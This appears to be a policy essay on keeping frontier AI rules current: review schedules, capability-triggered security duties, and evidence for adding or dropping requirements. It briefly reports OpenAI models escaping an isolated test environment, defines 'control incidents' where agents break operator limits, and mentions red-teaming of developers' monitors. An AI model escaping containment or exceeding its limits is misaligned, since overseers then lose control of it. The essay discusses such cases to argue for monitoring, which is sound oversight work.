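Britain is starting with voluntary good practice. The AI Security Institute argues in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) that AI progress has outpaced several methods of managing risk and that dangers now emerge earlier, during development. The institute sets out the technical practices it considers most urgent and plans to work with developers to establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". It says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements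 for frontier developers".

The institute has little choice, because it cannot make rules and needs companies' goodwill to test their models before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how fragile that goodwill is. In September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and access returned only after 17 days.

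Ministers may go further than the institute. On the day the institute published its plan, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said "We will legislate wherever necessary", according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that he also promised amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on reporting serious AI incidents and near misses.

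### Reviews on a schedule

The yearly review of the definitions in California's SB 53 produces only recommendations (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025), so the legislature has to pass a bill to change them. If the first review, due by 1 January 2027, found that a threshold was out of date, a new one would ordinarily take effect in January 2028 at the earliest. The review also concerns who the law covers rather than what they must do, and nobody is assigned to consider each year whether, for example, outside audits should become compulsory.

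Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the European Commission can itself change the compute threshold for systemic risk to keep up with technology. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, usually within three months. But the Commission acts "when necessary" rather than on a fixed date. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires a full evaluation only by August 2029 and every four years after that.

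A better design would combine California's yearly review date with Europe's power to act. The reviewer should examine duties as well as definitions, and publish its reasons even when it changes nothing.

### Duties that switch on with a capability

A capability-triggered duty, unlike the other mechanisms, takes effect without further action by officials, because the law states in advance what a developer must do once its model has a certain ability. Developers' own safety frameworks already work this way. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that recent models crossed thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which triggered stronger protections under their developers' frameworks. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends sorting models into categories of expected harm, each with safeguards chosen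 in advance. It also recommends that developers classify a model repeatedly, from before its main training (using estimates) until after deployment.

In an invented law, every frontier developer must meet a basic level of security for its model weights, and a stronger level is optional. The stronger level requires isolated servers and the approval of two employees for any copy of the weights, and it costs $30 million per model. It becomes compulsory like this:

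1. The regulator publishes a set of 40 network-attack tasks and sets the trigger at half of them.
2. The developer tests each model before wide internal use and after every material change.
3. If the model solves 20 or more tasks, the developer must tell the regulator within three days and install the stronger security within 30. Until it has done so, it may not release the model or give more employees access.
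4. If the model solves fewer than 20, the stronger security stays optional until the next test.

The law can reward weaker testing. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, each able to solve 26 tasks with good tools and plenty of computing power. One developer tests its model under those conditions, finds that it can solve all 26, and pays the $30 million. The other gives its model only an hour per task, records 16 successes and pays nothing, although its model is easier to steal.

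A developer can lower a model's test score without falsifying anything, by stopping the test early. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises two studies in which AI agents did better when testers allowed them more computing power. One of the studies, with the testing company Irregular, focused on cyber tasks.

One remedy is for outsiders to repeat the test. Suppose the regulator sends an outside team, which always finds the true result, to a random quarter of models. A developer that runs a weak test then has a three-in-four chance of saving $30 million and a one-in-four chance of having to buy the security anyway and pay a penalty. That penalty must exceed $90 million for weak testing to lose money on average. If the penalty were $1 million, the most California can charge for one violation, the regulator would have to retest about 97 percent of models.

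Retesting every one is realistic if a law covers a few dozen models a year, but the outside team needs a legal right of access. Under a voluntary arrangement like Britain's, a developer could release a model during the weeks when nobody was allowed to check it.

Alternatively, the law could presume that a new model has the capability unless the developer shows that it does not. Caputo and colleagues point out that capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, which is a good reason to put the burden on the developer. Even taken at face value, the careless developer's 16 successes out of 40 would not meet that burden, because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 26 to 55 percent and includes the trigger. The developer would need 13 or fewer successes and would also have to convince an assessor that its testers had made a serious effort.

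Anthropic applied a similar presumption to itself in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a weapons threshold. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by the commentator attacksurfaceai, OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards during development for models that have reached, or that OpenAI forecasts will reach, its "Critical" level of capability. Forecasts are especially useful for security because someone may steal a model before testing is finished.

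The presumption will sometimes make a company pay for security that its model doesn't need, and a developer with $10 million in revenue can't spend $30 million on a precaution. The law could limit the presumption to models that perform as well on general benchmarks as a model that has already reached the trigger. For weaker models, the initial requirements would depend on their own test results, and outside evaluators would repeat the tests to deter misreporting.

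### What evidence should promote a requirement?

Adoption by several developers is good evidence that a requirement is feasible, and incomplete adoption can be a reason to make it mandatory. METR notes that sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more did so later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one. Both richer and less rich companies had evidently been able to do it, but 19 months after the summit the rest still had not, despite their promise.

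An incident supports making a requirement mandatory only if the requirement would have prevented it or limited the damage. The July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is better evidence for requiring developers to monitor their models than for requiring them to isolate cyber tests from the internet. OpenAI's models escaped from an environment that was already meant to be isolated, so an isolation rule might have changed little. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that isolation alone is not enough, and says the company now monitors its frontier models in most settings, including all internal uses that involve tools.

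Legislators cannot wait for an incident that might be a catastrophe, so near misses should count too. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that three US agencies recently defined a near miss as an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a "control incident" but did not become one. In a control incident, an AI agent breaks its operator's limits without being instructed to.

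A usable test method matters most for requirements that a developer can carry out badly. An assessor can test monitoring by having an agent attempt something forbidden and measuring how long the alarm takes. METR and the AI Security Institute have both attacked developers' internal monitors to look for weaknesses, so assessors have a method to build on. OpenAI has also adopted safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Assessors do not yet agree on what makes a safety case sufficient, so for now standards should only require developers to write one.

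A usable method, plus either adoption by a few developers or a relevant incident or near miss, should be enough for regulators to make a requirement mandatory. They should not demand all three kinds of evidence, because insisting on an incident every time would delay each safeguard until something had already gone wrong.

### What evidence should retire one?

A saturated test needs a replacement, because the danger it was meant to detect has probably grown. The regulator should take a saturated virology benchmark off its list but keep the duty to test for biological weapons risks. Outsiders can notice that a test is outdated only if they know what it is. The White House has asked developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release but does not plan to publish its criteria, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*.

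Other companies' releases can make a threshold out of date. The AI Security Institute found that on cyber tasks, two recent open models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Under the invented law, a closed model that reached the trigger in January might have a freely available equal by August. Guarding its weights would then do less to keep that ability from attackers. The regulator could raise the trigger after checking that the model had no other dangerous ability worth stealing.

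It is harder to show that a requirement has no benefit. Suppose a safeguard halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years is about 95 percent with the safeguard and 90 percent without it, so a decade without one provides almost no evidence about whether the safeguard works. Officials should look at intermediate results, such as how often developers delayed a release or changed a safeguard because of a test. If eight developers ran a test on every model for three years, and it never affected a decision or revealed anything that a cheaper test had missed, the regulator could reasonably drop the requirement.

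### Standards take years and models take months

Even voluntary guidance is slow to produce. An international network of government AI institutes, founded in 2024, completed its first best practice document in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The US agencies that defined near misses included the definition in a list of ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces that work to a White House recommendation of July 2025.

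| Document | Start | Finish | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| British device security rules | First consultation, 2019 | In force, 29 April 2024 | About 5 years |
| EN 18286, the EU's AI quality management standard | Commission's request, 2023 | Adopted, 12 July 2026 | Over 3 years |
| International guidance on AI evaluation | Network founded, 2024 | Completed, July 2026 | About 2 years |
| US practices for AI incidents | Recommended, July 2025 | Published, 16 October 2026 | 15 months |
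| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Drafting began, September 2024 | Published, 10 July 2025 | About 9 months |

The comparison is rough because the starting points differ, but all five took longer than OpenAI needed to move through several models. The AI Security Institute published its evaluation of GPT-5.5 around the start of May 2026 and one of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, less than five months later. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in between.

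This is another reason to let a regulator maintain the list of tests outside the statute. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that a standards body review models up to 30 days before release and update its tests every quarter. According to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*, developers would take part voluntarily at first, and he suggested the review could later become mandatory. Quarterly updates would roughly keep pace with new models, but the move from voluntary to mandatory review also needs a date.

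### Frozen rules and permanent exceptions

A good argument for waiting is that a legislature that wrote today's testing methods into law could force developers to keep using them after better ones appeared. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes the industry's testing practices as a snapshot of a rapidly advancing science. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, agrees that premature rules could be badly designed and get in the way of progress, but adds that a mature understanding of AI risk could easily take decades. He would rather have companies adopt rough commitments early and revise them often, and he wants critics to look at how frequently companies make these revisions.

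Frequent revision works only if companies improve their safeguards, and under commercial pressure they may weaken them instead, as when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Voluntary arrangements also tend to continue after the reasons for them have gone. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the UK government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies, as its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* records, but three years later Britain still has no law requiring them to do so.

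The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission may be able to punish companies that break their voluntary White House commitments, because they made those commitments in public. Cato, a think tank that generally favours less regulation, thinks this gives the government some power without rigid rules, but it also questions how long a voluntary arrangement can last.

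Compulsory methods are much more likely than duties to become outdated, so the two should have different defaults. A compulsory test method could lapse after a year unless the regulator renewed it. The duty to test would continue, and the developer would have to justify its own method to an assessor until a new one was ready. Each optional requirement could have a deadline, at most two years away, for the regulator to make it compulsory, keep it optional or drop it, and to publish the evidence for its choice. An understaffed regulator might still renew every test method and put off making any optional requirement compulsory, giving the same explanation each time. The law should therefore let outsiders, such as assessors and the victims of incidents, demand an earlier review if they present new evidence.
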